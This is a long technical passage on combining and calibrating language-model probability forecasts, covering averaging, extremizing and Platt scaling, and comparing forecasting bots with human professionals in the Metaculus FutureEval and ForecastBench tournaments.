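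Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each sees a separate clue that multiplies the odds by four, either for or against the event. Each then forecasts 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. If both clues favour the event, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the right forecast is 16/17, or about 94%. The average is still 80%, because averaging doesn't treat two clues as stronger evidence than one. If the clues conflict, they cancel out, and the average of 50% is correct.

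Clues of this strength indicate the correct outcome 80% of the time, so two independent clues agree 68% of the time. These figures are enough to calculate the scores.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| Correct combination | 0 | 0.118 |

Averaging gives a better Brier score than either forecaster has alone, but it turns two calibrated forecasters into an underconfident one.

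Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events produces an underconfident forecast if the original forecasts sometimes disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the result to other kinds of forecast and shows that the degree of underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement.

A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For any set of forecasts with average p̄, p̄(1 − p̄) is larger than the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) by exactly the disagreement, D. If the individual forecasts are calibrated, the average forecast therefore implies a score that is worse than theirs by D. By the identity above, the average forecast's actual score is better than theirs by D, so it is 2D better than the implied score. In the example, D is 0.029 on average, the averaged forecasts imply a score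 of 0.189, and their actual score is 0.131.

A formula can undo this effect. Extremizing multiplies the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, by a constant a:

ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. With a = 2, 80% becomes 94%, because odds of 4 become odds of 16, and 50% does not change. That corrects every case in the example. A constant below 1 instead pulls forecasts towards 50%.

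Extremizing works here only because both forecasters started at 50%. Suppose that they start at 10%, or odds of 1/9. A favourable clue takes each of them to odds of 4/9, or 31%, and two favourable clues should give 16/9, or 64%. Extremizing the average of 31% with a = 2 gives 16%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a second constant:

ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

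With a = 2 and b = ln 9, 31% becomes 64%, which is correct. But the right value of b depends on the probability the forecasters started from. If a developer applied the same two constants to the original example, 80% would become 99.3% instead of the correct 94%.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes another correction that Ranjan and Gneiting proposed. It adjusts the average with a flexible curve, the beta transform, which can treat low and high probabilities differently. The developer estimates the curve and the forecasters' weights together.

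Ranges raise a similar problem. Suppose one forecaster's 90% range is 100 to 200 and another's is 200 to 300. Averaging the end points gives 150 to 250. Averaging the full probability distributions gives a wider range, about 110 to 290 if both distributions are bell-shaped. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* shows that when the forecasters are calibrated, averaging the end points gives better calibrated ranges than averaging the distributions, though still not perfectly calibrated ones. Language models' ranges are usually too narrow, so averaging their distributions might help by widening them.

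### Repeated runs of one model

Repeated runs have so much in common that their disagreement may be only noise. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but each run gives 50% or 90% at random. Events that a single run puts at 90% then happen 70% of the time, so its 90% forecasts are overconfident. The average of many runs is 70%, which is calibrated. Extremizing that average with a = 2 would raise it to 84% and make it overconfident.

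Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share. If every run gives 90% to events that happen 75% of the time, the average is also 90%. Extremizing with a = 2 would raise that to 99% and widen the gap from 15 points to 24.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that most of the calibration error is common to all runs. Liu and colleagues averaged five independent forecasts by DeepSeek-V3 across eight question sets, which lowered the average ECE only from 0.152 to 0.149 and the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.231. Their CHAIN system, which made about as many calls to the model but organised the evidence first, had an ECE of about 0.081.

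*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the average of ten forecasts still had an ECE of 0.12 to 0.15 for three older open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These figures don't show how much averaging reduced the error.

Noise accounts for more of the inconsistency between related forecasts than of their error. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. A measure of how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite were from adding up to 100% fell by 76%, from 0.047 to 0.011. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them cuts the noise to a tenth but does not reduce any error they share. On that assumption, noise made up about 85% of a single run's inconsistency, and even unlimited extra runs would improve the Brier score by only another 0.001.

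The amount of noise also varies between models. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four models on forecasting whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. For a typical trial, forecasts varied by about two percentage points over six runs, so averaging could improve the Brier score by only about 0.0004. But on 21% of a 150-trial subset, DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0% and 100% from one run to the next. Averaging should help much more in those cases, because it produces a probability between the two extremes.

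### Combining different models

Forecasts from different models are more likely to draw on separate information than repeated runs of one model. In the best-known early test, from 2024, Schoenegger and co-authors took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) recounts that the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. But with 31 questions, the test could reliably detect only Brier score differences of about 0.07 or more, assuming forecasts 15 points apart. It showed that a crowd of models could forecast well, but not that it equalled the human crowd. Schoenegger and co-authors did not investigate why combining the models helped.

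*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures how similar the models' errors are. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. A standard formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to work from 1965, converts the correlation ρ between k forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

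k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would raise that to at most about 1.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with added noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no evidence. The error on a yes-or-no question is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. In the two-clue example, the forecasters have no evidence in common, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.64. The formula correctly predicts how much averaging improves their Brier score, but it does not measure how much information they share. Models with a correlation of 0.77 could still have a good deal of separate information, which a better method than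 averaging might use.

To find which models to combine, Aitchison and colleagues had five models forecast 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and scored every permitted combination of five forecasts. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. For each of these models, they then found the best combination without it. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

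Aitchison and colleagues also stress that the best team did not take all its forecasts from one model, but their rules allowed at most three from any model, so it couldn't have. The team actually took fewer than three from any model, which is better evidence for mixing models. But the researchers chose it from 101 possible teams using the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals, so a new set of questions might well favour a different team.

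Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of calibration, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. They then tested whether two weaker models together could match the best one in their group. For each of 1,121 pairs, they fitted weights on half of the group's questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often a pair did at least as well as the best model.

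| Rule for combining two models | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of probabilities, weights fitted | 28.1% | 68.9% |
| Weighted sum of log-odds, weights fitted | 7.5% | 26.0% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 4.6% | 27.9% |

Much of the first rule's advantage may come from correcting the forecasts as well as combining them. Its weights don't have to add up to 1, so it can scale every probability down and remove a bias towards "yes". The fitted log-odds rule can't do this, because two forecasts of 50% always give 50%. In a control experiment, Peng and colleagues found that correcting individual models could not generally explain why weaker pairs beat the best model. Some ForecastBench questions have related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in one. Peng and colleagues split these parts at random between fitting and testing, which weakens the main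 test because outcomes used to fit the weights could be closely tied to outcomes in the test.

Adding more models made little difference. With the first rule, at least one two-member team of weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 of 16 groups. The count was 12 for teams of three, and 11 for teams of four and teams of five. Schneider and Schramm found that letting different models read each other's forecasts before averaging can help a little more.

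### Fitting a correction to past questions

To use Platt scaling, a developer finds the values of a and b that give the lowest log loss on a model's forecasts for resolved questions, then applies the same values to new forecasts. The value of a should be below 1 if the original forecasts were overconfident and above 1 if they were underconfident. A positive b raises every forecast, and a negative b lowers them all.

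The cancer-trial forecasts needed both kinds of correction. Every model's forecasts were too low on average, at 66% to 71% when 75% of the trials finished. DeepSeek's forecasts were also far too extreme. It answered exactly 0% or 100% on 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from using the base rate. Platt scaling improved the score to 0.148. The correction keeps forecasts in the same order, so almost all of that improvement must have come from calibration. A reduction of 0.075 in squared calibration error means the root-mean-square gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was at least 27 percentage points before the correction.

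A fitted correction can fail when the questions change. If the old questions mostly resolved "no" and the new ones split evenly between "yes" and "no", the old value of b will make the new forecasts too low. The correction can also fail when the model changes, because a newer version's forecasts may be less hedged and no longer need extremizing.

Leaked outcomes also bias the correction. A model that partly remembers the answers will look underconfident on old questions, so the fitted value of a will be too high, and the same correction would produce overconfidence on new questions. Douven's experiment shows how much memory can affect results. The leading models did about 36% better than small ones that run on an ordinary computer on all 208 questions in the original set, but about 9% better on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended.

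Douven still found that combining 15 models with fitted weights beat every single model and every plain average on those 94 questions. Douven fitted the weights on 160 older questions, and they worked on the newer ones even though the models may have remembered some of the older ones. A simple weighted sum of the models' forecasts, converted to a probability, did about as well as a neural network, but with so few questions the test could have missed small differences.

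### How the AIA Forecaster combines its runs

Researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, published *AIA Forecaster* in November 2025. Their system combines searching, averaging and correction, and they tested each part separately. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3, research a question independently. Each agent bases its next search on the results of its earlier ones.

A supervisor, which is also a language model, then reads the ten lines of reasoning and identifies where they disagree. It runs further searches to settle those points, for example on how often similar events have happened. It then produces a revised forecast with a confidence rating of high, medium or low. The system uses the revised forecast only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the plain average.

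The last step is Platt scaling with a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0. This turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92%, and 95% into 99.4%. The √3 comes from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), so the researchers did not have to fit it to their test questions.

They tested the parts on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
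| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor chooses one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor gives a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches, then revises | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

Averaging improved the score by 0.0042, and Platt scaling improved it by a further 0.0064. Asking a language model to combine the forecasts without new searches was worse than taking the mean. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

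The evidence for the searching supervisor is weaker than the researchers suggest. Its advantage over the mean is 0.0015, but the score of a single run differed by 0.0017 between two of their experiments (0.1182 and 0.1199). The full system scores 0.1076, the same as the mean with Platt scaling, so there is no sign that the supervisor helps once the forecasts are scaled.

The supervisor also did not improve the score on a second benchmark, MarketLiquid, which contains 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The full system scored 0.1258, and the same system without the supervisor scored 0.1242. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that a supervisor of this type did worse than a plain average in preliminary tests.

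On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the full system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, whose median forecast scored 0.1110. On MarketLiquid, the market price scored 0.1106, better than the system. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than the market price alone.

### Do the models hedge?

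The AIA researchers conclude that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of training on human ratings, and give two examples of o3's reasoning. In one, o3 put the chance that a US corporate bond index would rise over a month at 62%, then lowered it to 60%. In the other, it lowered the chance that a swimming world record would survive from 98% to 97%, to allow for unknown risks. The index rose and the record survived, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether a forecast was too cautious. The swimming question also covered the Paris Olympics, when a record may be more likely to fall.

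Platt scaling provides better evidence, because its improvement of 0.0064 came entirely from calibration. The root-mean-square gap between the average forecasts and the observed frequencies must therefore have been at least eight percentage points before scaling. Scaling helped by moving the forecasts away from 50%, so they had been underconfident.

Averaging can explain only a little of this underconfidence. If the single runs had been calibrated, the best straight-line correction would move the average forecast away from the base rate by a factor of

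V / (V − D)

where V is the variance of the single forecasts across questions and D is the average disagreement. In the two-clue example, V is 0.09 and D is 0.0288, which gives a factor of 1.47. That moves 80% to 94%, as it should.

The AIA runs disagreed much less. Their D, which equals the improvement from averaging, was 0.0042. With this value of D and any base rate between 25% and 75%, the formula adds less than four percentage points to an average forecast of 80%, while the √3 correction adds 12. Most of the underconfidence was therefore probably present in the single runs.

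Leaked search results may also have contributed. The researchers had a language model flag leaks, checked 502 search results by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of all results revealed later information. That estimate is probably too low, because the hand-checked sample contained three times the usual share of flagged results, which made the detector appear to miss fewer leaks than it did. Adjusting for this gives about 3%, which would mean the detector missed about two-thirds of the leaks. Excluding the forecasts affected by flagged results barely changed the Brier score (0.1161 against 0.1159), but this check did not account for the leaks the detector missed.

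### Why extremizing is a form of Platt scaling

The researchers also prove that extremizing is a special case of Platt scaling. Raising the odds to the power a gives

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Dividing the top and bottom by pᵃ turns this into 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵃ). The log-odds of that probability are a × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is Platt scaling with b = 0.

Extremizing usually multiplies the mean log-odds of several forecasts by a constant d. This mean is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds, so the method is Platt scaling with a = d and b = 0, applied to the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean.

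The choice of mean affects the result before any correction. For forecasts of 50% and 90%, the ordinary mean is 70%. The odds are 1 and 9, and their geometric mean is 3, which corresponds to 75%. This more extreme result can offset some of the underconfidence that averaging causes. On the AIA questions, the correction worked slightly better with the ordinary mean than with the geometric mean (0.1076 against 0.1085). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a small advantage for averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, in tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also notes that this method reduces the effect of a failed run. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and counts as 50%, the ordinary mean falls to 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

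### Corrections for other questions and models

To test whether a correction carries over to different questions, the AIA researchers fitted Platt scaling to the question set of Halawi and colleagues and applied it to their own forecasts on ForecastBench. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1104. Fitting it to the ForecastBench questions, while leaving out each question in turn, gave 0.1071, so about half of the benefit was lost when the correction came from different questions. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, lost even more of its benefit, scoring 0.1097 when fitted to the ForecastBench questions and 0.1134 when fitted to the Halawi set. A more flexible correction can follow the peculiarities of one question set more closely, which makes it less useful on another.

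Extremizing also improved human forecasts on these questions. The best value of a was 1.72 for the superforecasters' median and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. The superforecasters' median combined forecasts from about eight people per question, who may well have had separate information, so averaging could explain more of its underconfidence than of the AIA Forecaster's.

Other models needed different corrections. In preliminary tests for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Platt scaling slightly improved the forecasts of Kimi K2.5 but gave no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. InfoDelphi had to make the average forecasts of GPT-5.4-mini less extreme, which it did by moving them halfway towards 30%. This would turn an average of 80% into 55%, while the AIA correction would turn it into 92%. Copying either formula to a new model without checking it on that model's resolved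 forecasts could make calibration much worse.

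## Complete forecasting systems in live tournaments

Most of the experiments so far asked models about events that had already happened. A live tournament avoids leakage, because every system forecasts events that are still undecided. The entrants are complete systems that search for news, reason, average several runs and often correct the result. Their scores measure how well each whole system forecasts, but are weaker evidence about any single step.

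### How the FutureEval tournaments work

Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast automatically. It now calls the series FutureEval. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their record on the platform and their clear explanations, answered 99 of the same questions.

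The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see what the professionals had said, but they could use slightly more recent news.

For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

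Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots forecast 80% and the professionals 90%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −11.8. If it doesn't, the bots gave the actual outcome 20% and the professionals gave it 10%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1), or +69.3. The average score over many questions is 100 times the difference in the teams' average log loss, and zero means the teams did equally well.

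### The record against professional forecasters

The last column of the table shows how far the bots would have to miss, at random in either direction, to get each average score if every event had a true chance of 50% and the professionals always forecast 50%. For example, bots that forecast 30% or 70% at random would score about −8.9.

| Season | Bots in the team | Average score | 95% interval | Equivalent error at 50% |
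|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 22 points |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 20 points |
| First quarter 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 27 points |
| Second quarter 2025 | 10 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 29 points |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 8 points |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 4 points |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% probability that they are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the table. With a standard error that large, the test would fail to detect a true nine-point gap, the size of the one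 in late 2024, about one time in five.

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be due to chance, but the further change from spring to summer could be (p = 0.784). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in summer, compared with nine of the ten in spring.

Wilson and Bash note that all questions were yes-or-no until the first quarter of 2025, when Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice ones. In spring 2026 the bots scored −2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on numerical ones. They were near parity overall because their lead on numerical questions roughly offset their deficits on the other types, including the yes-or-no questions that most calibration research uses, though all three samples are small.

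### How Metaculus chose the ten bots

Since 2025, Metaculus has picked the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and taking the top ten. It ranks them by the sum of their peer scores, which compare a bot's logarithmic score on each question with those of all the other participants. Using the sum favours bots that answer more questions.

Bots qualify for the team on separate questions, so a bot cannot join through luck on the questions used for the comparison. But the qualifying questions come from the same season, so nobody could have chosen the team on the first day. A user who had to choose ten bots in advance might have done worse. Metaculus chose the professionals by their earlier results, which is closer to the choice a user faces.

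The selection also matters because most bots are much weaker. In summer, all 274 bots combined scored −12.1 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the chosen ten. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

Weaker members' larger errors are one likely reason for the big team's 12-point deficit. The team's median may also have been too cautious, since averages of forecasts based on separate evidence tend to be. Scoring that median with and without Platt scaling, fitted to an earlier season, would show how much of the deficit came from excess caution and how much from weaker forecasts.

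### What the calibration curves show

The organisers published calibration curves for the first two tournaments, and the curves differ. In *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, Liptay (2024) found that the nine-bot team was biased towards "yes" in the third quarter of 2024. Events it forecast at 29% happened 12% of the time. The professionals were reasonably well calibrated, although events in their highest forecast group, which averaged 83%, happened 72% of the time.

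The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent in a way that fits this bias. For example, the chance that cryptocurrencies would be worth more than $1.5 trillion in total should equal the chance of a value between $1.5 and $2 trillion plus the chance of a value above $2 trillion. On questions like this, the bots' probabilities for the two parts added up to an average of 24% more than their probability for the whole, compared with 2% more for the professionals.

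Liptay measured discrimination as the average forecast for events that happened minus the average forecast for events that did not. The difference was 36 percentage points for the professionals and 21 for the bots. The bots were worse on both calibration and discrimination, but a formula could have fixed only their calibration.

A quarter later, the bot team was a single program, pgodzinai, and both sides appeared well calibrated. The professionals won because they knew more. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai. Their forecasts were also more extreme, with the highest fifth averaging 87% and the lowest fifth 2%, compared with 76% and 7% for the bot. A calibrated forecaster with less information should stay closer to the base rate, so the bot's narrower range does not mean it was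 hedging.

Some of pgodzinai's calibration may have come from its design. Metaculus reports that Phil Godzin, who created the bot, told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes". The bot made three forecasts with GPT-4o and five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. It also forecast related questions together to keep the answers consistent. Nobody ran the same bot without these steps, so their separate effects are unknown.

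Both sets of curves have only five points, each based on roughly 20 to 25 questions. At a true frequency of 30%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The curves could reveal a large bias, such as the one in the first tournament, but not a modest one.

The spring 2026 analysis reports scores but no calibration curve. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This would happen if the professionals still gave more extreme forecasts. Suppose they say 95% where the bots say 90%. The professionals then gain 5 points on the bots each time the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. The pattern could arise if the bots hedge, if the professionals are overconfident, or if both are well calibrated and the professionals have better information.

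### Many models with one simple prompt

Metaculus also enters its own bots, which differ mainly in their language model. It entered 65 in spring 2026. Each generally searches for news once, gives the results to a model with a prompt of about 30 lines, collects five forecasts and combines them. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.

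These bots provide one of the few live tests of reasoning effort. Metaculus entered eight models twice, once at a standard setting and once with more reasoning, and all eight scored better with more reasoning. If the setting made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries. But the bots all answered the same questions, and models tend to make similar errors, so that figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

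The advantage of high effort varied by model. GPT-5.1 had an average peer score of 11.3 with high effort and 4.6 without it, compared with 8.9 and 6.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.6 and 6.5 for GPT-5.2. The search was a separate step that the model did not control, so more reasoning probably didn't mean reading more news, although it may have in FutureSim. The peer scores do not show whether the extra reasoning improved calibration, discrimination or both.

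Changing the source of news made less difference. Eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements, including no search. The best two scored 3.5 and 3.2. The second, which used the news service AskNews, had a 95% interval entirely above those of only three others. This is a cautious test, since bots that answer the same questions can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap.

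### Whether elaborate procedures beat a better model

For the first year, a good model with the simple prompt was hard to beat. Metaculus's best bot of this type came fourth in the third quarter of 2024 with GPT-4o, sixth in the next quarter with o1-preview, then first with o1 and second with o3. Liptay was surprised that a single prompt did so well against bots that used several agents and chains of prompts.

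The simple bots no longer rank at the top. The best of them came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers in the autumn and concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. Scaffolding is the software around a model that runs searches, calls the model repeatedly and combines the results.

However, some of the apparent benefit of scaffolding in the spring ranking may have come from newer models. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. Other developers could switch to new models as they came out, and nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Use of GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's score, the highest of any feature in the survey, but this was not significant after correcting for 33 tests.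 Newer models are also not always better, since GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1 with the same prompt.

According to an overview of Metaculus' *FutureEval* benchmark, good scaffolding improves forecasts by as much as an estimated nine months or so of progress in the underlying models, but better prompting alone cannot raise a weaker model to the level of a leading one. Most winning developers average several forecasts, apply a statistical correction and keep their probabilities between a minimum and a maximum. These limits reduce the penalty for a confident mistake. Moving a 99.9% forecast down to 97% lowers the score by about 3 points if the event happens and raises it by 340 if it doesn't.

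The developers in the spring survey disagreed about whether to make forecasts more extreme. Such disagreement is to be expected if some bots hedge and others are overconfident, as the AIA Forecaster and InfoDelphi were before correction.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to public data, such as share prices and conflict records, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The overall ranking weights the two kinds equally. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the benchmark has reported a Brier Index since March 2026, on which always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The new scale does not change the rankings.

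In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first among the AI entrants and was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

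The claim of parity with the superforecasters is based on tests that found no significant difference. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that a system equal to the superforecasters would score at least this badly about one time in seven. Cassi's result is therefore the strongest evidence for parity. The other three results are compatible with parity but also with modestly worse performance.

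The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a single round from 2024 cannot represent people who are still forecasting. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

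Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) checked whether the entrants improved on it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price they were given. None had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Equal scores on these questions may mean only that both are about as good as a price they have already seen. The same problem affects Prophet Arena.

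### Plain models and purpose-built agents

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard allows search tools, extra training and combinations of models, to record the best performance by any method. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final answer. The company Torchcast held the top three places on the preliminary leaderboard in July. Its system of several agents combines its own trained models with commercial ones.

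Estimates of how far plain models lag behind such systems are rough. Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* started from Metaculus's nine-month estimate of the lag and extended the trend for plain models. It estimated that the best systems would score about 31 points on FutureEval's model leaderboard, compared with 36 for top professionals, and would match the professionals in about six months. Several people in the field told Alexander that nine months was too low.

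By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the lag at about six months and expected plain models to match top humans by the end of the year. Both estimates are about accuracy rather than calibration alone. An agent's lead over plain models could come from better search, which mostly improves discrimination, or from correcting its probabilities, which improves only calibration. A developer could add such a correction to a plain model in minutes, so it would be useful to know how much of the lead comes from the correction.

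Other live results place agents close to skilled humans. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests, and reports that the agents are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning. Top human forecasters now use AI for research, so the human standard also depends partly on AI.

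A system that forecasts ordinary questions well may do worse on other kinds, and one that is well calibrated across a whole tournament can still be badly wrong on one subject. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the institute tested conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, and AI systems did significantly worse. Forecasts about AI progress have also been too low. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. One such miss would not prove miscalibration, but Alexander describes it as part of a yearly pattern.

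### What a tournament score leaves out

Bots with very different faults can get nearly the same head-to-head score. Suppose the professionals give some events a 90% chance and the rest 10%, and are perfectly calibrated. The table shows three bots forecasting the same events.

| Bot | Its forecasts | How often those events happen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows as much as the professionals but hedges | 80% and 20% | 90% and 10% | −3.7 |
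| Knows as much but is overconfident | 96% and 4% | 90% and 10% | −3.4 |
| Is calibrated but knows less | 88% and 12% | 88% and 12% | −4.2 |

Extremizing would bring the first bot level with the professionals but make the second one worse. No formula would help the third, which needs better information. A developer could not tell from the scores alone which remedy to use. The bots' rise from −20.0 to −1.25 could likewise have come from better calibration, better discrimination or both.

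Luck also affects the scores. In late 2024, pgodzinai gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company, apparently because it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion instead of the true $3.6 trillion. The professionals gave a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from a factual mistake. This one answer raised its average over that season's 96 questions by 1.3 points, about the size of the whole gap in spring 2026.

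When entrants differ in model, search, averaging and correction all at once, a ranking cannot show which step made a system better. Researchers can find out by removing one step at a time, as they did for *AIA Forecaster*. Metaculus applied the same principle to live questions with eight pairs of bots, in which one bot reasoned more than the other. Calibration curves for those pairs would directly test whether reasoning makes stated probabilities more trustworthy, with no risk of leaked outcomes.
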